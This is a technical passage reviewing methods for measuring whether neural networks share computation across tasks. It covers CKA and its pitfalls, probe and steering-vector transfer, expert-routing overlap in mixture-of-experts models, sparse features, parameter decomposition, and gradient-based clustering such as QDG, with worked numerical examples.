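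For two tasks in one network, the cleanest way to match inputs is to use the same content under two instructions, such as "Add: 88, 22" and "Subtract: 88, 22". *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) does something similar with fast and slow thinking, computing CKA at each layer on only the question's tokens. In models where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, this works only if the instruction comes first. If it comes last, the question's tokens have the same activations under both instructions, so CKA is always 1.

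Items can also match in structure instead of wording. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs items that follow the same abstract rule but share no words, so word overlap can't explain a high score.

Pairing the wrong inputs can make two networks' representations look less alike than they are. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) compares small networks, each trained to compute one property of a permutation (a reordering of a list). Some pairs of properties are related, in that one equals the other computed on a transformed permutation. For example, the number of places where a list rises equals the number of places where the reversed list falls. When both networks read the same 4,096 permutations, average CKA is 0.1375 for related properties and 0.0903 for the others. The difference is small, and random relabelling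 would produce it about 1.5% of the time. For all eight relations tested, giving one network the correctly transformed permutation produces higher CKA than giving both the same permutation or using a control transformation.

If no sensible match exists, as with subtraction and verb agreement, the researcher has to fall back on averages and covariances.

### How reliable the measures are

Too few items can inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the standard formula's score approaches 1 as the number of columns grows relative to the number of rows, even for random, unrelated tables. For tables of independent random numbers with *n* rows and *p* columns each, the expected score is roughly *p*/(*n* + *p*). With 4,096 columns, the score is about 0.95 for 200 rows, one per problem, and 0.29 for 10,000.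 Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but a task dataset of a few hundred items still needs the debiased formula, which removes this effect. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that, among vision models, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, whereas a version sensitive mainly to close neighbours needed 30,000.

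CKA also depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that are related by an invertible linear map, so they contain the same information, but their CKA is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which approaches 0 as *M* grows. Two independent features give this formula if their variances are *M* and 1 on task A, and 1 and *M* on task B. With *M* = 10, CKA is 0.20.

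The opposite error is a high similarity score despite an important difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found this error in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* when they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, to judge whether a film review was positive.

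| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (initially 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Projection-weighted CCA finds the directions in the two representations that correlate best and averages the correlations. It looks best in the table but failed another check, placing layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. Over all their language tests, Ding and colleagues report average rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy of 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. These averages are too close to show which measure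 is best. The deletion result is more worrying for comparing tasks, because if the wording of the problems accounts for most of the variance, CKA between addition and subtraction will mostly measure wording.

A few unusual items can also dominate the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's representations of 10,000 images and moved those of one class further away, in a direction that kept the classes separable. One linear classifier still labelled both versions with over 90% accuracy, but CKA between them fell almost to 0. Moving a single image far enough also produced a very low score. They prove that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the smaller group's share of the items. For one outlier among 10,000 items, that factor is 0.0001. *The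 Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reproduces the fall in CKA when the classes stay separable and presents a measure that stays stable. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations also lowers CKA.

Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They gave the first and last layers a high CKA, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the chart of CKA between layers resemble a Christmas tree. Nobody manipulates a language model this way before comparing its tasks, and the researchers say that some of the transformations may not arise in many applications, but outliers and shifted groups do arise naturally. For example, the gap between a dataset's two templates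 may be larger under one instruction than under the other.

High scores can also mislead. The same study compared a network that had learned to classify images, one that had memorised random labels, and one that was untrained. Their early layers had high CKA, although their filters looked drastically different. This is probably because similar images produce similar activations in almost any network. Giving one network the same content under two instructions can cause the same problem, because the content alone makes the two arrangements alike. The researcher can regress the similarities between the raw inputs out of both tables before comparing them, and can use an unrelated instruction, such as "Repeat: 88, 22", as a baseline.

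*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of measures, covering 24 of them with six tests on language, image and graph models. No measure does best throughout. CKA ranks first on language, eighth on images and 11th on graphs, while RSA doesn't stand out in general. One test matters most for comparing tasks because it is close to the question of shared computation. It checks whether a measure can separate models that rely on different features, after training them on data in which an artificial clue reveals the answer to varying degrees. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scores 1.00 in the image and graph examples presented in the paper, but only 0.38 in the language example, BERT on film reviews, despite ranking first on language overall. The best measures in that example, which compare which items are each other's nearest neighbours, score 0.64.

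*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) resets or randomises a layer's weights and measures the resulting accuracy. Linear CKA again predicts that accuracy less well than either the disagreement between activations or the divergence between outputs.

### A controlled test of task overlap

All those tests concern networks trained on the same or similar tasks. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the tasks. They trained pairs of image classifiers on identical pictures, each containing a shape, a digit and a colour, and changed only the labels. With no overlap, one network learned shapes and the other digits. With partial overlap, each network learned two attributes, one of which was common to both. With full overlap, both learned all three. CKA between the two networks rose as the overlap increased.

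This is the most direct evidence that CKA responds to shared tasks, but the number of classes is a confound because it rises along with the overlap, from 8 and 10 to between 80 and 100, and then to 800. Finer labels make each network represent more of the picture, which could raise CKA even if the tasks had nothing else in common. Training two networks on equally large but unrelated sets of labels would separate the two explanations.

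Li and colleagues also varied how many image classes the two networks had in common. CKA again usually rose with the overlap. But on two of the standard image collections, networks with fewer classes in common were more alike when tested on familiar kinds of image. They suggest that with more classes in common, the features were more spread out, which made the differences between them larger.

### Testing whether a readout transfers

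Comparing whole representations mixes together everything the activations contain. To isolate one property or direction, a researcher can find a readout for it on task A and then test that readout on task B.

To test a probe, the researcher trains it on activations from A and measures its accuracy on B. Part of any failure may come from B being hard to read, so a fairer score divides by what a probe trained on B achieves:

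transfer = (accuracy of A's probe on B − chance) / (accuracy of B's own probe on B − chance)

If chance is 50%, A's probe reaches 70% on B and B's own probe reaches 90%, the transfer is 0.5.

An offset between two tasks can also make a probe transfer poorly when both tasks use the same direction. Suppose a truth probe is trained on English sentences, where true ones lie at +1 along some direction and false ones at −1, so its threshold is 0. If true Spanish sentences lie at 6 on that direction and false ones at 4, the probe classifies them all as true. It scores 50% on an equal mix of the two, although the direction separates them perfectly. Subtracting each language's mean before applying the probe fixes this. Researchers should therefore report transfer with and without the subtraction.

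A steering vector is a direction that changes behaviour when the researcher adds it to the residual stream. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* gives the example of a vector for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The researcher adds the vector while the network does a different task and compares its behaviour with the baseline. A random vector of the same length is a necessary control, because adding any large enough vector will change the output.

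A subspace can be used in a similar way, but it covers several directions. The researcher finds the directions that carry the first number in addition problems, then runs the network on "88 - 22 =" and replaces only the part of the activation along those directions with its value on "98 - 22 =". If the answer changes from 66 to 76, the network reads the first number from the same directions in subtraction as in addition. The post also proposes deleting directions found on task A to see whether this changes the network's behaviour on task B or makes a concept unreadable there.

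| Readout | What success on B shows | What failure on B can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The same direction carries the property, or something correlated with it, on both tasks | A different direction, a shifted threshold, or no such information on B |
| Steering vector | Later layers respond to the direction on B | Separate machinery, or the wrong layer or strength |
| Subspace swap | B's answer depends on the same directions | B uses other directions, or keeps a second copy elsewhere |

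Only the last two readouts test whether later computation uses the direction. Even when a steering vector works, the network may never produce that direction on B by itself. Swapping avoids this problem because the replacement comes from another of B's inputs. Results can vary widely between tasks and models, as they did when Feldhus and colleagues swapped activations between answer formats.

### Similar activations, different processing

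Comparing activations assumes that the network processes similar representations in similar ways. A network's function also only loosely constrains its representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this for two-layer linear networks, whose output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, in *Not all solutions are created equal*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output the same but can change the hidden activations almost arbitrarily.

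In one example that bears directly on task trees, a network learns where each of a set of items belongs in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant, so the similarities between those activations show no sign of the hierarchy. A tree built from them would be wrong, although the network's outputs contain the correct one. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

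Some solutions are less arbitrary. Those with the smallest weights all produce the same similarities between items, which reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the raw inputs. If the solution instead minimises the size of the activations and output weights, the similarities follow the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards task-specific representations, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs and good generalization do not. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave the same result. Developers usually penalise large weights during training, which might push language models towards the less arbitrary solutions. However, this is a guess based on much simpler networks, and even the smallest-weight solutions would mix input similarity with the hierarchy.

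*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that very similar representations nearly always support similar accuracy, though similar accuracy often occurs with dissimilar representations. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of function. If two representations are alike up to a simple transformation, a suitable readout can do equally well on both, but the network's own later layers may use them differently. For example, "Add: 88, 22" and "Subtract: 88, 22" may produce nearly identical activations in the layers that process the digits, even though later layers perform different calculations.

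Activations can also contain information that the network doesn't use. A probe might read from them whether 88 is even, although the network never uses this to find the sum. The idle unit in the imaginary tripling and copying network also makes the two tasks' average activations more alike, though neither task needs it. Dissimilar activations don't rule out shared computation, because two tasks can use the same MLP block on representations that differ mainly in vocabulary. For a task tree, activation distances are most useful for proposing groupings at each layer, which the researcher then has to test by intervening on the network.

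## Counting the units active on both inputs

One way to measure sharing is to record which units are active on each input and measure how much the two lists overlap. This is coarser than comparing activations, which uses the exact value of every unit. Counting active units works best in networks whose units are often exactly zero, or that use only a few of their parts at a time.

### On/off patterns and open paths

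Many networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which passes on a neuron's value if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Each neuron then works as a gate that is either on or off. The Hamming distance compares two inputs gate by gate:

distance = number of neurons that are on for one input and off for the other / number of neurons

This treats every neuron separately, although a signal has to get through all the layers to affect the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, count whole paths instead. A path starts at one of the input numbers, goes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. It is open for an input if all of its neurons are on. In the networks they analyse, the output is a sum over the open paths, in which each path contributes its input number multiplied by all the weights along the way. Their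 neural path kernel for two inputs *x* and *x*′ is

kernel = (*x* · *x*′) × (number of paths from any one input number that are open for both)

If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, we can find the number of common paths by counting the neurons in each layer that are on for both inputs and multiplying the counts.

Take a network with two input numbers and two layers of three neurons, and compare the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2).

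| Neuron | Value before the gate | For (2, 1) | For (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 1) | first number + second number | 3, on | 3, on |
| B (layer 1) | first number − second number | 1, on | −1, off |
| C (layer 1) | second number − first number | −1, off | 1, on |
| D (layer 2) | A − B | 2, on | 3, on |
| E (layer 2) | B + C | 1, on | 1, on |
| F (layer 2) | B − C | 1, on | −1, off |

Three of the six neurons are on for one input and off for the other, so the Hamming distance is 3/6 = 0.5. Each input number has 2 × 3 = 6 open paths for (2, 1) and 2 × 2 = 4 for (1, 2). One neuron in the first layer and two in the second are on for both inputs, so 1 × 2 = 2 of these paths are common to both, one through A and D and the other through A and E. The dot product *x* · *x*′ is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and multiplying it by the two common paths gives a kernel of 8.

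Now suppose that A were off for (1, 2) and the other gates stayed as they are. The inputs would have no open path in common, because every open path they share runs through A. The kernel reflects this loss, but the Hamming distance would rise only from 3/6 to 4/6, since it weights all gates equally.

The path count is better for comparing tasks without the factor *x* · *x*′, which measures how alike the raw inputs are. The fraction of open paths that two inputs share also shrinks quickly with depth. If they share 80% of their open neurons in every layer of a 30-layer network, they share only 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, of their open paths. Nearly every pair of tasks would look unrelated, so it is better to compare logarithms or report the overlap layer by layer.

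Some evidence suggests that the gates matter a great deal. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained an image classifier, froze its gates, and trained new weights from scratch using those gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 79.7%, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary network and 67.1% with frozen gates from an untrained network. They conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. However, the new weights were trained to fit those gates, so the result doesn't mean that two inputs with the same open paths must get the same answer.

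The method doesn't apply directly to most current language models. Many of them use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons are rarely exactly off, and the researcher has to choose a cutoff for counting a neuron as active. A transformer's attention heads and residual stream also create many routes that this kernel doesn't count.

### Which experts the router chooses

Mixture-of-experts language models do make explicit on/off choices. They replace each of the usual MLP blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The simplest version, the switch transformer, picks one expert per layer. For that case, *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes measuring the distance between two inputs as the fraction of layers in which they go to different experts. If two tokens go to the same expert in 18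 of 24 layers, the distance is 6/24, or 0.25.

When the router picks several experts, the Jaccard index can replace the yes-or-no match. Two sets of eight experts with four in common have an index of 4/12, or 0.33. To compare whole tasks, researchers usually average the router's weights over each task's inputs, then compare the experts with the highest averages.

Recent measurements of this kind seem to contradict each other. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into nine domains such as mathematics and law. In three models, the average Jaccard index between two domains' top experts was about 0.87. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MMLU with GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and found an index of 0.054, slightly below the 0.071 they expect from random sets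 of experts. Both studies used versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counted. Wang and colleagues recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, which would increase the overlap. Wang and colleagues also kept every expert with a high average weight, including those that any text would use. Deng and colleagues averaged the weights over the tokens of the model's answer. They then subtracted each expert's average weight on general English text, which removes all-purpose experts, and kept the eight experts with the largest increase.

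So the less-used experts could still be quite specialized at 0.87, and the tasks could still share much of their machinery at 0.054. The subtraction removes the trunk of a task tree, as does a minimal pair whose halves are both arithmetic. A researcher can compute the measure with and without the subtraction and use the gap as a rough estimate of the trunk's size.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the common experts matter. A group of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in the layers they list. Suppressing the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct MMLU answers from 0.39 to 0.12, 0.09 or 0.03, depending on the layer. The model then gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with suppressing random experts or other experts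 used equally often. Accuracy clearly depends on the committee, but the drop may come from losing so much of a layer's output rather than from anything particular to those experts.

### Routing across languages

For languages, the evidence from routing is more consistent. Deng and colleagues selected GSM8K experts separately for English, Chinese and Spanish in the middle layers of the same model. The average Jaccard index between languages was 0.458, over eight times the index between GSM8K and MMLU in English. In those layers, then, the choice of experts depends more on the task than on the language.

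The restriction to middle layers is important. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that routing differs between languages in the early and late layers but becomes similar in the middle ones, and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. A tree built from the first layers would presumably group tasks by language, while one built from the middle layers might group them by operation. Averaging over all layers would mix the two groupings.

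Two interventions suggest that experts active on both inputs contribute to performance. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, steering the router towards middle-layer experts that are often active on the task in English improved performance in other languages, while steering in other layers made it worse. Deng and colleagues trained models to route problems in a weaker language more like the same problems in English. When they reused the layers and experts chosen for Chinese to train on Arabic and Bengali, they kept roughly half of the improvement over ordinary training.

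### How load balancing changes the overlap

The router's choices also depend on a detail of training that has little to do with the tasks. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

loss = *N* × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × average probability the router gives it)

Here *N* is the number of experts. With two experts, the loss is 1 if each gets half the tokens and half the probability, and 2 if one expert gets everything.

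The effect depends on which tokens the shares cover. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most open-source training code computes these shares over a micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. Those texts often come from one domain. If they are all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, so no expert can specialize in it. Qiu and colleagues instead computed the shares over the whole batch, which mixes many domains. No expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15 with micro-batches, but many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with whole batches. The models trained with whole-batch shares also predicted text better.

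*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly found more specialization in a model that balances its experts without an added loss than in one that balances them within each text. The routing overlap between code and prose could therefore differ greatly between two models because their developers balanced the load differently. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), routing lined up clearly with tasks only when the training loss explicitly rewarded it, and accuracy was about the same either way. Comparing pairs of tasks within one model is safer than comparing overlap figures across models.

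### Different neurons inside the same expert

Two tasks can also use the same expert for different purposes. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked for the narrow topics and patterns that best predict when the router chooses each expert, and found that the topics and patterns for a single expert usually fall into many unrelated groups. So when the router sends two inputs to the same expert, that is weak evidence that they need the same operation.

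In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted neurons inside the experts. These neurons use a smooth activation function, so the researchers ranked them by the size of their contribution rather than by whether they were on. A neuron's contribution to one token is its activation times the router's weight for its expert times the length of its outgoing weight vector. Its score is the square root of the sum of its squared contributions over all tokens.

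One study selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share 6.25%. Choosing the same experts doesn't fully explain the overlap within domains, which was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected if each expert had supplied the same number of neurons at random.

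These percentages are the number of shared neurons divided by the size of one set, so they are higher than Jaccard indices. A 20% overlap between sets of equal size corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.2/(2 − 0.2), or 0.11.

Answer format had a large effect here too. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice and free-text inputs shared 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% or 67%.

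### Features that are active on both inputs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so two tasks may have a neuron in common by coincidence. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these roles. It is a second, smaller program that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + sum of (strength of each feature × its direction)

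Most features have zero strength on any given input, so the active ones are easy to list. The overlap between two inputs is the Jaccard index of their lists.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made this measurement across languages in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a related kind of dictionary that approximates a model's MLP blocks. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on paragraphs about many topics in English, French and Chinese, and listed the features active anywhere in each paragraph. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard index between a paragraph and its translation, with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends, much as in the routing results. It was also higher than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages.

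The count depends on how finely the dictionary divides features. As researchers make a dictionary longer, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Suppose a short dictionary describes both "44 + 22 =" and "88 - 22 =" with the features "number", "operator" and "equals sign". The Jaccard index is 3/3, or 1. A longer dictionary might split "operator" into "plus" and "minus", which reduces the index to 2/4. If "number" also splits, into "number being added" and "number being subtracted", the two inputs share only "equals sign" and the index falls to 1/5, even though the network and the inputs haven't changed.

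Using one dictionary for every pair of tasks removes part of the problem, but the dictionary may still split some subjects more finely than others. If it has many narrow features for arithmetic and only a few broad ones for grammar, two arithmetic tasks may look further apart than two grammar tasks for that reason alone. Repeating the measurement with several dictionary sizes would show which distances keep their order. A researcher can also merge features that point in nearly the same direction, or select only features that affect the answer, as circuit methods do.

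### Splitting the weights instead

Features describe the activations that a network produces, whereas shared computation concerns the operations that produce them. Parameter decomposition deals with the operations directly by splitting the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The method looks for parts that add up to the original network:

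weights = part 1 + part 2 + … + part *n*

Each part is a full set of weights, though most of its entries may be zero, and it can extend over several layers. Training the decomposition favours simple parts and requires that a few of them be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Two inputs share computation to the extent that they need the same parts:

shared computation = parts needed for both inputs / parts needed for either

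An ideal decomposition of the imaginary network for tripling and copying would put the common unit's weights in one part, the tripling unit's in a second, and the copying unit's in a third. The idle unit's weights would go into a fourth part that no input needs. The index would then be 1/3, as with ablation, rather than the 1/2 from the activation count.

This is probably the most direct definition of shared computation, but it takes a lot of compute to apply. The 2025 work by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only toy networks, and the result was sensitive to the settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a successor from the same year, uses simpler parts and checks that the output stays the same when the supposedly unneeded ones are removed by random amounts. It handled slightly larger toy networks. Christensen and Riggs adapted it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small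 Transformer Models* (2025) and found parts of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. A reliable index would require dividing a whole language model into meaningful parts, which is much harder than finding some of them.

### Twenty tasks in one small network

In a network with a few hundred units, researchers can ablate every group of units and check whether the counts mean anything. One such network has 256 recurrent units, which receive their own earlier activations as input at each time step. It learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, or choosing the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes after a delay.

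Here a unit counts as engaged in a task if its activation depends on the stimulus. The measure is its task variance:

task variance = variance of the unit's activation across stimuli, averaged over time

A unit whose activation is 5 for every stimulus has a task variance of zero. Like a minimal pair, task variance therefore misses units whose activation depends only on which task is under way.

After the network was trained on all 20 tasks together, its units fell into about 15 clusters, each involved mainly in its own subset of tasks. One cluster was specialized for responding away from the stimulus. Another was involved both in comparing two stimuli shown together and in comparing two stimuli separated by a delay.

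For any two tasks A and B, each unit also has a relative score:

score = (variance on A − variance on B) / (variance on A + variance on B)

The score is 1 for a unit engaged only in A, −1 for one engaged only in B and 0 for one engaged equally in both. Plotting it for all the units shows patterns that a single overlap figure, such as a Jaccard index, would hide. For example, every unit engaged in the immediate comparison was also engaged in the delayed one, but some units were engaged only in the delayed one. We would expect this pattern if the delayed task contains the immediate one.

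Two of the tasks present the same pair of two-part stimuli, but one requires a choice based on the first part of each stimulus and the other on the second part. The units divided into one group for each task and a third group for both. Ablating the first task's group ruined performance on that task and left the other decision tasks intact, while ablating the shared group damaged performance on all the decision tasks. In this case, the variance counts correctly predicted which units each task needed.

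Whether clusters appear depends heavily on the network's design. Among 256 networks with different settings, the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) made the most difference. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five clusters. With functions that level off at high values, about 80% had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed. The reason for this difference is unclear. Training order also mattered. When the network learned the tasks one after another, with protection for weights that earlier tasks relied on, most units were engaged in both of the two-part tasks.

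So a network without clusters may still have related tasks, with each operation spread over many units. Rotating the activations has a similar effect, since it mixes the units and changes the relative scores but preserves every distance between activations. Counting units makes sense only if individual units are meaningful parts of the computation.

### Active units that don't matter

Even with well-chosen units, a count of active units includes some that contribute nothing, like the idle unit in the tripling and copying network. The count also misses any unit that both tasks need to stay off, such as a neuron that would suppress the correct answer if it switched on.

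Zhou and colleagues weight each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, which would exclude the idle unit. This weighting would still include two neurons that cancel each other, for example if one adds 3 along some direction in the residual stream and the other subtracts 3. Both would rank high on every task where they are active, although ablating them together would change nothing.

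## Comparing gradients and the influence of training data

A gradient shows how strongly the loss depends on each weight, whereas a count of active units doesn't show how strongly the answer depends on each unit. Comparing the gradients from two inputs tests whether training on one would also help with the other. If it would, the network presumably uses some of the same computation for both.

### From a training step to a dot product

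Let *g*(A) be the gradient of the loss on input A. A training step on A with step size ε changes the weights by −ε*g*(A). To find the effect on another input B, multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which B's loss changes with that weight, and add up the results. For a small step, this gives

change in loss on B ≈ −ε × *g*(A) · *g*(B)

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to study how much learning from one example affects the loss on another. If the dot product is positive, a step on A lowers the loss on both inputs. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on B, and if it is zero, the loss on B barely changes.

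In the imaginary network for tripling and copying, the gradients are (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0) for tripling and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) for copying, so their dot product is −0.5. For a step of 0.2 on tripling, the approximate formula predicts that the loss on copying rises by 0.1. It actually rises by 0.12, from 0.125 to 0.245. The extra 0.02 comes from curvature, because the gradient changes during the step. Halving the step size would reduce this error to a quarter of its size.

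A researcher can also measure the effect directly by taking the step on A, recording the new loss on B and restoring the weights. This measurement accounts for curvature and works with any training rule, but it requires more computation. For 100 tasks, the dot products require 100 gradients, while the direct method requires 100 updates and about 10,000 measurements of the loss.

Both methods mix two things together: whether the tasks use the same weights, and whether the network's current errors on them call for the same change. The neural tangent kernel separates these by using the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss. For a network with one output and the loss used here,

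kernel = (output gradient on A) · (output gradient on B)

*g*(A) · *g*(B) = (error on A) × (error on B) × kernel

where the error is the output minus the right answer. The output gradients in the example are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1), so the kernel is 2. The errors are −0.5 and 0.5, which gives the dot product of −0.5 again.

Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives a cosine of −0.67 for the loss gradients and 0.67 for the output gradients. The tasks conflict only because one answer is too low and the other too high. If further training of the outgoing weights corrected both answers, the loss gradients would become zero, but the kernel, which is the dot product of the output gradients, would still be 2. The kernel is therefore a better measure of shared computation, while the loss gradients are better for predicting the effect of the next training step.

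A language model has one output for every possible next token, so the researcher has to choose which outputs to compare with the kernel. A sensible choice is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers in a minimal pair.

### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Gradients can also help find tasks that nobody has defined in advance. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that a language model's abilities consist of discrete skills, which they call quanta. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), looks for these skills by clustering single predictions, each consisting of a token and the text before it. It has four steps:

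1. Compute the loss gradient for every prediction and divide it by its length.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of these normalized gradients, which is their cosine.
3. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, so that a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities. This treats the predictions as points joined by links of varying strength. It uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to give each point a few coordinates, then groups points whose coordinates are close.

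Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back). They chose 10,000 tokens on which the loss was below 0.1, meaning the model gave the right token a probability of at least 90%, and excluded tokens that the model could have copied from an earlier repeated phrase. They left out the gradients of the embeddings, partly because these might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

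The researchers used QDG to group a language model's predictions into 400 clusters. Many, though not all, reflected a coherent skill. Most clusters involved predicting one particular token, and the researchers judged that the predictions in such a cluster usually had a common reason beyond the token itself. Some clusters were more abstract, such as one for continuing numerical sequences, in which the predicted numbers varied. In a model trained on children's stories, QDG found a cluster for predicting "time" after "Once upon a" and another for predicting a comma after phrases such as "One day".

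The single-token clusters are a problem for comparing tasks. A loss gradient starts at the output and passes back through the weights for the predicted token, so when two predictions are of the same token, the signal reaching every layer is partly the same. Leaving out the gradients of the output weights doesn't remove that shared signal. Sums in digits and sums in words could look similar just because both answers are "66". Using the same answers for every task, as in the two-by-two design, prevents answer tokens from making one pair of tasks look more similar than another.

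Michaud and colleagues call QDG "neither very principled nor scalable". It assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which they consider unlikely because the loss on most tokens falls gradually across several model sizes. They also suggest that some skills may depend on others in a hierarchy, whereas QDG produces a flat list of clusters. In a test on artificial sparse-parity tasks, gradients were more similar within tasks than between them, but the cluster sizes didn't reproduce the known task frequencies.

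Later work has reduced the computation the clustering needs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) extends the clustering to 100,000 predictions by compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. Spectral clustering is impractical at that size, so the paper uses *k*-means instead, a simpler method that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres.

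*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters tokens by a related quantity, the susceptibility, which describes how parts of the network respond to a small change in the data. The clusters it finds in a Pythia model with 14 million weights also appear in larger models. Reasonable changes to the clustering settings make little difference to the clusters, although their boundaries can move. Nobody has yet demonstrated the analysis on the largest models.

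A single prediction may also depend on two skills at once. In three-digit addition, predicting a digit of the answer depends on its position and may also require a carry. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) first clusters these digits by how their loss changes during training. The clusters separate the digits by position but not by carrying, and no cluster consists of more than 51% carries. When the paper tracks loss changes along separate directions in weight space, it also finds clusters for carrying. A single gradient similarity score for each pair of inputs could miss carrying in the same way, because the difference in position may dominate the score.

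### When the cosine is zero

A cosine of zero can mean that two inputs depend on entirely different weights, or that they depend on the same weights but in perpendicular directions. Squaring every entry of the gradients before taking the cosine separates these cases:

| Two gradients | Weights involved | Cosine | Cosine after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) | The same | 0 | 1 |
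| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | Different | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) | The same | −1 | 1 |

QDG gives both zero cosines an angular similarity of 0.5 and the opposed gradients 0, so it places two inputs that need opposite changes to the same weights further apart than two inputs with no weights in common. That ordering makes sense for deciding what to train together, but not for measuring shared computation. Tripling and copying are one such opposed pair, with a cosine of −0.67 before squaring and 0.67 after.

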